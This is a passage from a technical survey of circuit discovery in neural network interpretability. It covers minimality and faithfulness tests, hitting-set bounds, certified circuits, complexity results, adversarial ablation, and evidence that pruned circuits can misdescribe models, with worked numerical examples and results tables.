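Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter kind of test is monotonic. In this test, the circuit has to stay close to the model on every input in some region, whichever values the ablated parts take from inputs in a second region that contains the first. Switching a part back on replaces a range of possible values with one value from that range, so the worst error can't increase.

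The proof also requires that if one image produces certain values in some parts of the network, and another image produces certain values in other parts, a single image in the region can produce both. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every network with more than one layer. The second layer's values are determined by the first layer's, so no image can combine the first layer's response to one image with the second layer's response to a different one.

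In the ReLU network, suppose the circuit keeps only the third term, and the other two take their values from another input z. The output is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) + x = x, so the circuit is faithful. Adding the first term back gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(z) + x, which is wrong whenever ReLU(z) differs from ReLU(x). The addition breaks the circuit because the first two terms are sure to cancel only when they are computed on the same input. Researchers therefore have to check real networks for removable groups even after using the stricter test.

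### Bounding the smallest circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful one. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. If the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a blocking set is any group of parts whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. Otherwise, adding parts to it could produce the unfaithful network left after removing that set, which monotonicity rules out.

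Conversely, any circuit that contains at least one part from every blocking set is faithful, because the parts outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set.

The method tests the removal of single parts, then pairs, then triples, and so on. After each stage, it computes the minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far and tests that set as a circuit. If the circuit is faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and the method continues with larger groups.

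Without E and F, the score in the earlier example is 4 × A × max(B, C × D). This score is monotonic because adding a part never lowers it.

| Groups removed | New blocking sets | Minimum hitting set | Score of that circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parts | {A} | A | 0 |
| Pairs without A | {B, C} and {B, D} | A, B | 4 |

Nine tests, consisting of four single removals, three pairs and two hitting sets, are enough to prove that the smallest possible size is two. A greedy pass can still end with A, C and D, which is subset-minimal.

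If the test is not monotonic, the bound can be wrong. In the exclusive-or network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output, so the method would count each as a blocking set and give a lower bound of five parts, although a faithful circuit needs only one.

Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in theory, but modern solvers often do it quickly. Finding the blocking sets takes more computation. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, while GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges form about half a billion pairs.

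### Circuits certified over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues tested these ideas on four small image networks. One recognises handwritten digits (MNIST), one everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The parts are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

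The researchers ran a single greedy pass in two ways. The sampling version accepted a removal if the circuit's output stayed within a fixed tolerance of the network's on three images. The certified version accepted it only if a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, could prove that the output stayed within the tolerance under every small change to those images. The researchers joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input so that the verifier could calculate limits on the difference between their outputs. The maximum change to each pixel was between 0.001 and 0.015, depending on the dataset.

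| Dataset | Parts in network | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that stay faithful | Certified circuit: average size | Certified circuit: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling version took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on images almost identical to the ones used to find them. The certified circuits were all faithful by construction and had, on average, one to three more parts than the sampled ones. A wider range of inputs requires a larger circuit. When each pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits stayed faithful, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

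A circuit fails if its output for the right class changes too much, even when that class still scores highest, so these failure rates don't mean that the circuits usually give wrong answers. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the digit circuits to keep half of the network's original lead over the second choice, 73% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful. The sampling version also used only three unaltered images. Adding slightly altered copies would presumably have caught some of the failures with little extra work.

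In another experiment they kept the images fixed and let the ablated parts take any values that the network produces on similar images. Of the circuits found with zero ablation, 38% to 58% stayed faithful, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation. Certification took up to 90 minutes. On the digits it gave circuits of 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, so a guarantee doesn't always require a larger circuit.

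Finally, they combined both requirements and applied the hitting-set method to 50 digit images, with groups of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound. Some of the greedy circuits matched the bound, and some hitting sets were faithful. These circuits are the smallest possible if the test is monotonic for this network. Binary search was the fastest method but gave the largest circuits.

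Verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain difficult, so researchers who study language models have to rely on sampled prompts.

### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so it can help show the limits of what better algorithms could achieve. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of circuit search in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts. It defines a circuit as sufficient if it gives exactly the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are off. It considers two versions of this requirement, one for a single given input and one for all possible inputs.

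A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

| Problem | One given input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
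| Find one that is also subset-minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a blocking set of at most u neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Fast | Open |

The problem is harder when the circuit must work on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit can be difficult. To check it on a single input, you only have to run it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete versions can be translated into logic puzzles, which solvers often handle well in practice. If computer scientists are right about how these classes of problem relate, the hardest version has no efficient translation of this kind.

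Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even if the network's depth, its weights and the circuit itself are all small. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage the user chooses. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of method that only have to work with high probability or on most inputs. The same limits apply to finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output and the smallest blocking set.

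Some useful problems remain manageable, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, or checking whether removing any k neurons from a chosen group leaves the network's output unchanged. The running time of this check grows steeply with the size of the group but only moderately with the size of the network, so it is practical for small groups.

These worst-case results show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but GPT-2 small may not be one of them. Training might produce networks that are easier to search, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They argue that ACDC can't solve the hard problems in general because it is fast, but that it often finds something interesting because quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. This could explain the unnecessary edges in published circuits, but so could a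 badly chosen threshold. Their analysis also mostly requires a circuit's outputs to be identical to the full network's, whereas researchers accept some loss. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying whether allowing this loss makes the problem easier.

### The criterion for the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues needed a test that would not reject backup heads, which seem useless as long as the main heads work. For each head v in the circuit C, they looked for a set K of other heads such that v matters once K is gone. The head's minimality score is

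|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|,

where F is the average logit difference. Every one of the 26 heads had a score of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference.

The scores vary widely. Removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when the other two duplicate token heads are already removed. Removing either backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even when all the name movers and negative heads are already removed.

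This criterion tests whether every head has some effect, and a circuit can pass it while containing parts it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits. A circuit that includes both sub-circuits passes the test, because each part matters without the other sub-circuit, even though half of the circuit could be removed. They wanted it to pass because the model uses both halves, but local minimality would reject it.

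*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Niels and Iván from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, describes results that are harder to defend. In their main example, the network adds the outputs of three parts. Part A does the task perfectly, while one of the others always outputs +1 and the other always outputs −1. Removing just one of the constant parts ruins the answer, so the circuit of three parts counts as minimal, even though A alone is just as faithful. The constant parts are a removable pair, like the two ReLU terms.

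The criterion also doesn't depend on whether removing a part helps or hurts. The circuit of A and −1 counts as minimal because removing −1 makes a large difference, even though it's an improvement. In Wang and colleagues' results, removing the third name mover, 9.6, after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Under the criterion, this increase counts as evidence that the circuit needs 9.6.

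Dividing the network into smaller parts can also make unnecessary components look essential. If two components that output +1 and −1 form a single node, its output is always 0, so removing it changes nothing and the test correctly finds it unnecessary. Splitting it into two nodes makes both look essential, because removing either one alone changes the output. Whole heads or layers are therefore worth testing as well as the small parts inside them.

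### Comparing a circuit's edges with useless ones

Removing an edge almost always changes the score slightly, so researchers have to decide how small a change is negligible. Shi and colleagues compare it with the changes caused by removing edges that are probably useless. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes on an average prompt. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times shows what changes to expect from useless edges. They call an edge of the original circuit unnecessary if they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of these removals. They also correct for the number of edges tested.

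They applied this and two other strict tests to six published circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
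| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. In its main table, the documentation circuit passes the test, but in its appendix the circuit fails, with fewer than half of its edges distinguishable from useless ones.

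Shi and colleagues deleted edges, starting with the least important, to see how many they could remove. They could remove about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth in the indirect object circuit, without reducing faithfulness. The indirect object circuit's faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed edges, which is further evidence that the usual metrics are not monotonic.

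The circuits did better on two more lenient tests, which compare them with random circuits. The indirect object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained transformers also did more damage than ablating equally many edges elsewhere in the model. But for the indirect object and later-year tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage ablating it does, especially with interchange ablation.

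The minimality test examines edges one at a time, so it can't find pairs of edges that could be removed together. It also depends on the random paths being useless. If they have almost no effect, as in the documentation model, an edge with a tiny effect can still differ from them enough to count as necessary.

### What to test at each size

The number of possible removals determines which test is practical. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU, or very roughly two per second. At that speed, the running times are as follows.

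| Parts in circuit | Removals to test | Number of tests | Time | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Every group | 4,096 | 34 minutes | Subset-minimal |
| 20 | Every group | About 1 million | 6 days | Subset-minimal |
| 100 | Groups of up to three | 166,750 | 23 hours | No removable group of up to three |
| 1,000 | Single parts and pairs | 500,500 | 3 days | No removable part or pair |
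| 32,000 | Single parts | 32,000 | 4 hours | Locally minimal |

Testing every group works with any metric, so it is the best choice for circuits of up to about 15 parts. Each test takes longer on a larger model. Binary search takes only 20 to 25 tests even for circuits with millions of edges, but it shows only that the circuit needs one particular edge. Running Shi and colleagues' comparison on a random sample of the edges can then give an estimate of how many are unnecessary.

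When there are too many groups to test, it makes sense to start with those most likely to be removable. These include parts whose attribution scores have opposite signs and similar sizes, all the parts within one head or layer, and heads that seem to do the same job. If the circuit still passes the test without a group, the next step is to run the greedy loop again.

Proving that a circuit is cardinally minimal takes much longer because it requires ruling out every smaller circuit in the network. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 498,000 circuits of up to three heads, so checking that a four-head circuit is the smallest would take three days. Checking a five-head circuit would take more than three months.

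## Checking whether the circuit is what the model computes

A circuit can be small, give the right answers and still misdescribe the model. Pruning selects circuits that perform well with few parts on one set of prompts, but the model may handle those prompts differently. Some searches only require the circuit to reach a target loss on the task, not to match the model's output.

The clearest evidence comes from a replication of Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are forced to be zero. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori trained two-layer models of this kind on simple stories and pruned them with almost the same step-function masks as Gao and colleagues. The main difference was that Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of their mean, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The circuits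 looked interpretable, as they had in the original work, and Drori then compared them with the models they came from.

### The right answers from the wrong rule

One task was a simplified version of indirect object identification. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer every time:

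- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If Alex replaces Mia, and both Leo and Alex are male, the rule based on the first name gives "him" and the rule based on the second gives "her".

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, counting only "him" and "her". If it relied only on the second name, the figure for same-gender prompts would be close to zero, so it must mainly use the first. (The drop from 0.89 to 0.81 could mean that the second name has some influence.)

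Drori ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct pronoun, which is close to the model's performance. But many of the 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on prompts where both names had the same gender. These circuits used the second name to choose the pronoun, although the model mainly uses the first. More test prompts of the original kind would not have revealed this, because both rules give the correct pronoun on all of them.

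### Missing steps and nodes that change roles

In a simpler task, the model had to continue "when mia was at the park" with "she". In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word back to the name. The circuit included this head's values but none of its queries or keys, so the head gave every position equal weight. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large on names and almost zero on other words, so their average over the sentence mostly contained information about the name.

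Someone who studied only this circuit would conclude that the model averages over the sentence, when it actually finds the name. The two mechanisms should behave differently on longer sentences. If the value is 4 on the name and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.5 over eight words but 0.25 over 16. A head that finds the name should be much less affected by the extra words.

Drori also found nodes whose activations changed when the rest of the model was off. One of the examples below is from a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

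| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun choice, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Pronoun choice, layer 1 attention | At the end, signals the first person's gender and lowers the score of "him" | At the end, does not depend on the first name |
| Punctuation, layer 1 MLP | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | At the end, does not separate questions from statements |

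The change in the layer 0 node may be fairly harmless. Suppose the node receives +2 on every name from one source and −2 on female names from another, so its total is 2 for male names and 0 for female names. If the search removes the first source, the totals become 0 and −2, which still differ by the same amount. An offset like this can't explain the changes in the other two nodes, because in the full model they don't carry the information that the circuit gets from them.

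Parts can also change roles in larger models. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads of the indirect object circuit remained, but the name movers' contributions changed sign, and the model systematically preferred the wrong name, choosing the right one only 17.7% of the time. Yet its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was lower than after removing heads at random (74.6 compared with 140.1). Faumi was studying model compression, but the result also matters for circuit searches, because it shows that a part can survive pruning and have the opposite of its original effect.

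Circuits built from substitute models, such as cross-layer transcoders, can leave out steps too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of separate one-step computations, which gave the same output but hid the order of the model's steps.

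### How normalisation lets a few nodes stand in for many

Transformers apply layer normalisation to the residual stream before each layer and before the final prediction. This divides the vector by a measure of its size, so a small vector gets scaled up more than a large one.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 to the final vector in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10. The rest of the vector has a length of 24 and is at right angles to that direction. The whole vector then has a length of √(10² + 24²) = 26, so after normalisation the component in that direction is 10/26, or about 0.38.

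Suppose a circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes, leaving a component of 1, and ablation shrinks everything else to 2.4. The vector's length is then √(1² + 2.4²) = 2.6, and dividing by it gives 1/2.6, which is again 0.38. The two nodes have the same effect as the original 20 because the model now divides by 2.6 instead of 26.

Drori confirmed that the final vector was smaller in pruned models than in the originals. To prevent the extra scaling, Drori divided each vector in the circuit by the amount recorded from the full model. In the example, this would reduce the two nodes' component to 1/26, or 0.04. As expected, circuits with frozen scales had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

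Freezing the scales did not reliably prevent the search from selecting the wrong rule. It improved the circuits' performance on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened it in a model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that the search settings might be the cause, since they were tuned separately for each model and could by chance have worked well for one and badly for the other.

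After pruning, Gao and colleagues also fit a multiplier and an offset to the circuit's output scores, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A multiplier can turn a small lead for the right answer into a confident prediction, which lowers the loss without adding any nodes.

### Removals whose errors cancel

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a more general cause in a reply to Drori's post. A search that ablates many nodes completely can remove nodes that matter a great deal if the errors from removing them cancel out.

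Suppose five parts contribute these amounts to the right answer's lead:

A = 1, B = 5, C = −3, D = 4, E = −6.

The full model has a lead of 1. The contributions of B, C, D and E add up to zero, so a circuit containing only A also has a lead of 1 and appears perfect. But removing only B from the full model lowers the lead to −4, and removing only D lowers it to −3, so the model gets the answer wrong in both cases.

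Large networks offer many opportunities for this. With 30 parts, there are about a billion possible sets of removals, and the search has to find only one whose errors add up to roughly the right amount.

Here the search for a minimal circuit conflicts with the aim of describing the model. B, C, D and E can all be removed together, so a subset-minimal circuit can't contain all five parts. A alone describes the output well if the other four contributions cancel on every input, but if they cancel only on the task's prompts, A will fail on others. Either way, someone who knew only about A would not expect an edit to B to change the answer.

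### Leaving some of the discarded parts on

If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, it should not matter which of the other parts are on. Researchers can therefore test the circuit by ablating only some of the other parts. In the example, B, C, D and E can be switched on or off in 16 ways, and seven of these give a lead of zero or less. Removing B and D while keeping C and E gives the lowest lead, 1 − 3 − 6 = −8.

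Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this kind of test on a small language model with four layers. They first split each of its weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. About 10,000 of these parts do something in the model. In a test of a circuit, the strength of each part is

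m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where g is 1 for a part that the circuit needs and 0 for a part that it can do without, with intermediate values also allowed. The number r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can be on, off or partly on. Researchers can draw r at random, or use an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts all the values of r to make the loss as large as possible.

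Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability that each of two circuits for this prediction assigns to "her", depending on how the researchers set the parts of the model outside the circuit.

| Search method | Parts in circuit | Others ablated | Others set at random | Others set by adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all other parts ablated | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
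| With random and adversarial settings | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit contains real parts of the mechanism. Four of its parts carry information from "princess" to "lost" indicating that the subject is female, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Almost the same parts influence the output most in the larger circuit. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small circuit lacks the parts that suppress other predictions.

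Ordinary checks would not have revealed this. The six parts also gave "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The lady lost", so the circuit worked on a prompt outside the search. Random settings were not strict enough either, because a search that used them without an adversary found a 14-part circuit, and an adversary again pushed the probability below 0.0005. Random errors can offset each other, as in the five-part example, where the average lead over all 16 combinations is 1, the same as in the full model.

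Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the effect of removing a step from the model and from a circuit. Their model closes the bracket in "< u , v >" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention outputs in the second of its four layers lowers this to 0.015. They then removed the same outputs from a 158-part circuit. With all the parts outside the circuit turned off (complete ablation), the probability stayed close to 1, which made an essential step look unnecessary. When an adversary controlled the outside parts instead, the probability fell to 0.021, much as in the full model.

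### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary with no limits would reject good circuits too. In a network with superposition, many unused mechanisms may each add a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each adds either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is typically about 1 in magnitude. An adversary that switches off all the negative ones leaves about 50 positive ones, for a total of about 5, which may be enough to change the answer. The circuit would then fail the test even though the model wasn't using any of the 100.

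Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same settings for every text in a batch. Settings that exploit the noise on one text are unlikely to work on the others, so the adversary has to find flaws that recur across texts. Sharing settings does little when the test uses only one prompt, as with "The princess lost". Some of the 150 parts in that circuit may only control noise, so the true mechanism could be smaller.

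The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. When they tested their whole decomposition on a batch of 128 texts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They do not know how many steps a good decomposition should withstand. They suggest requiring the description to hold up under the ablations people are likely to make in practice, for example when editing a model.

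### Circuits that do better than the model

A circuit that performs better than the full model has left out something that affects the model's answers. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, found such circuits in AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each category, they scored the connections by how much they contributed to its output, removed the lowest-scoring ones and measured how well the remaining circuit's output could replace the original.

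The median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. Removing connections improved the score at first, and it peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's, with 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to resolve competition between categories. If so, a circuit without the competing pathways gives a clearer signal for its own category but leaves out part of how the network chooses among all 1,000 categories. Removing the negative name movers from the indirect object circuit has a similar effect.

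Bushnaq and colleagues take scores higher than the full model's as further evidence that circuits found without an adversary are unfaithful. But their 150-part circuit also scores higher than the model when everything else is off, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 instead of 0.586. Both searches optimized for a high probability of "her", not for matching the model's probabilities. A high score is therefore a reason to examine what the search removed, but it doesn't show whether the circuit is nearly complete or very incomplete.

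### Circuits for tasks the model never learned

A powerful search may find a circuit even if the model has no mechanism for the task. To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods" with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct word.

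The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Drori found the difference somewhat reassuring but still worried that so few nodes were enough for a meaningless task. The model represents gender, so the search only had to connect that information to two arbitrary words. Finding a small circuit for an ordinary task is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

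Searches for circuits can succeed even in untrained networks. Drori cites earlier studies in which masking parts of a randomly weighted network gave good performance on vision tasks. This differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that random networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. Those subnetworks still need training, whereas the masked networks keep their random weights.

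*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis seemed to find a response to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes running each interpretability method on a copy of the network with random weights as well as on the trained one. A result counts as evidence only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. For example, if a search needs 10 nodes in the trained model and 12 in random copies to reach the same loss, the 10-node circuit is weak evidence about what training produced. It would be much stronger evidence if the random copies needed 300.

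Resetting only one block of layers can show whether a result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained model can show when the result appears during training. Conmy and colleagues used reset networks in this way to test ACDC and subnetwork probing. These controls do not detect every problem. A search could pass the random-network test and still choose the rule based on the second name, because that rule depends on information the model has learned.

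### Evidence that some pruned circuits are real

The replication does not refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted, because Drori used smaller models, different tasks and zero ablation. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. However, mean ablation would also have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a bad idea.

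Gao and colleagues tested whether the model needs their circuits by ablating them. The model's performance collapsed, and the damage was slightly greater for larger, more accurate circuits. The model therefore relies on the ablated nodes, but the test doesn't show that it uses them the way the circuit does.

In a related test, Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one hurt the model and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit tested did poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and may only keep other activations in their normal range, so Drori was not convinced that the test measured faithfulness well.

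The best evidence for Gao and colleagues' circuits comes from predictions about the full model. Their bracket-counting circuit outputs either one closing bracket or two. A later head in the circuit detects a nested list when the averaged "open bracket" signal is high enough.

Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the circuit closes two brackets when the average over all tokens is above 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly closes both. With 20 tokens the average is 0.1, and the circuit closes only one, so this mechanism should fail on long nested lists. It should also fail on a flat list if an earlier comment contains an unmatched open bracket, since two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and the circuit closes two brackets instead of one.

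Gao and colleagues found both failures in the unpruned model. On long lists, the errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. Neither kind of input was part of the original task, so a circuit that worked only because its errors cancelled on the search prompts would probably not have predicted these failures. Drori's same-gender prompts are a similar test, and many of the pronoun circuits failed it.

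The quote-closing circuit treats one attention query as a constant, and they also tested this simplification on the model's whole training distribution. Replacing the query with a constant in the full model raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so the simplification appears reasonable beyond the task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* goes further, trying to explain individual weights across the full training distribution without first pruning the model for a task.

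Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. Any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and any supposedly irrelevant node must be replaceable with its value on any other input. Their circuits met the first requirement only for some tasks, and the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

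They still defend mean ablation as a practical compromise, arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. That is plausible for a fixed circuit, but a search can select the circuits that unusual activations help. Their case against interchange ablation is stronger. One of their tasks requires the model to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The paired prompts use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search includes that part.

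### Warning signs and how to check them

Comparing activations and writing new prompts take little computation, so it makes sense to do them before running an adversary or repeating the search on random networks.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| More than one rule fits all the search prompts | Write prompts on which the rules disagree, and run both the circuit and the model on them |
| Circuits from repeated searches disagree on new prompts | Compare each circuit with the model on those prompts before interpreting any of them |
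| A head keeps its values but loses its queries or keys | Compare its attention pattern in the circuit and the model, then force equal attention in the model and see whether it can still do the task |
| A node is active on different words in the circuit and the model | Change the node in the full model and see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts |
| The final vector is much smaller in the circuit | Use the full model's normalisation scales and measure the loss again |
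| The search removed parts that have large effects individually | Restore random subsets of the removed parts, then let an adversary choose the subset |
| Ablating a step hurts the model but not the circuit | Repeat the ablation in the circuit with some of the outside parts switched on |
| The circuit outperforms the model | Restore the removed parts in groups to find which ones lower the score, and search again for a circuit that matches the model's probabilities |
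| The search finds a small circuit for every task | Run it on a nonsense task and on networks with random weights, and compare circuit sizes at the same loss |

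## Checking whether another circuit would do as well

A circuit can pass all the tests so far even when another circuit would do as well. In the six-part network that completes the sentence about Mary and John, parts A and B are enough, but so are A, C and D. A search that ends at one of these circuits doesn't show that the other exists.

The easiest way to look for another circuit that does as well is to repeat the search after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the order of removals or the sample of prompts. The two circuits in the example contain four distinct parts between them and share one, so their overlap is 25%.

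### Penalising overlap with the first circuit

Repeated searches can keep returning to similar solutions. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues therefore make it costly to reuse edges. They train a mask for every edge of GPT-2 small and minimise

task loss + λₛ × edges kept + λ꜀ × completeness loss + λₒ × edges reused from the first circuit.

The completeness loss is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The last term penalizes reusing parts of the first circuit. For example, suppose that each part kept from the six-part network adds 0.1 to the loss. The first search selects A and B, which add 0.2, over A, C and D, which add 0.3. If each reused part adds another 0.2 in the second search, A and B add 0.6 while A, C and D add 0.5, so the second search selects A, C and D.

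On the indirect object task, this method found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, circuits from two searches with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%, which a researcher could mistake for agreement on a common mechanism. On tests of grammar and Python documentation, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was right more than 90% of the time.

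The two indirect object circuits overlap much more if we count nodes, at 64%. But each contains about 70% of all the nodes, so two random selections of that size would overlap by 54%. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for the task, averaging 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges were in all 20 circuits, and 7,382 were in at least one. They take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core, but 20 random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would together cover about 14,300 edges. The searches therefore selected from a limited pool of edges and always included the same 11, which by themselves gave more than 90% accuracy.

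### A circuit of three edges

Starting from those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest circuit that still did the task. They found one with three edges, which chooses the right name 86.7% of the time with everything else set to zero. The edges form a single path from the token encoding to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

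Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to. This suggests how so few edges could be enough. The circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the circuit succeeds because "John" appears more often, and it relies on a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit.

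Chen and colleagues say that none of the three edges is indispensable. This is true of the full model, where removing any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. It can't be true of the three-edge circuit by itself, because removing any edge disconnects the output from the input. Removing any two edges from the full model lowers accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the path, so the second removal must lower accuracy in some other way.

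The three edges are harder to replace as a group. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy until they separated the prompts by the order of the names. It then needed less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

However, separating the prompts makes the task easier. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the first name. If every prompt has this order, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting that the other name is repeated. The new circuits therefore don't show that the model has another way to do the original task.

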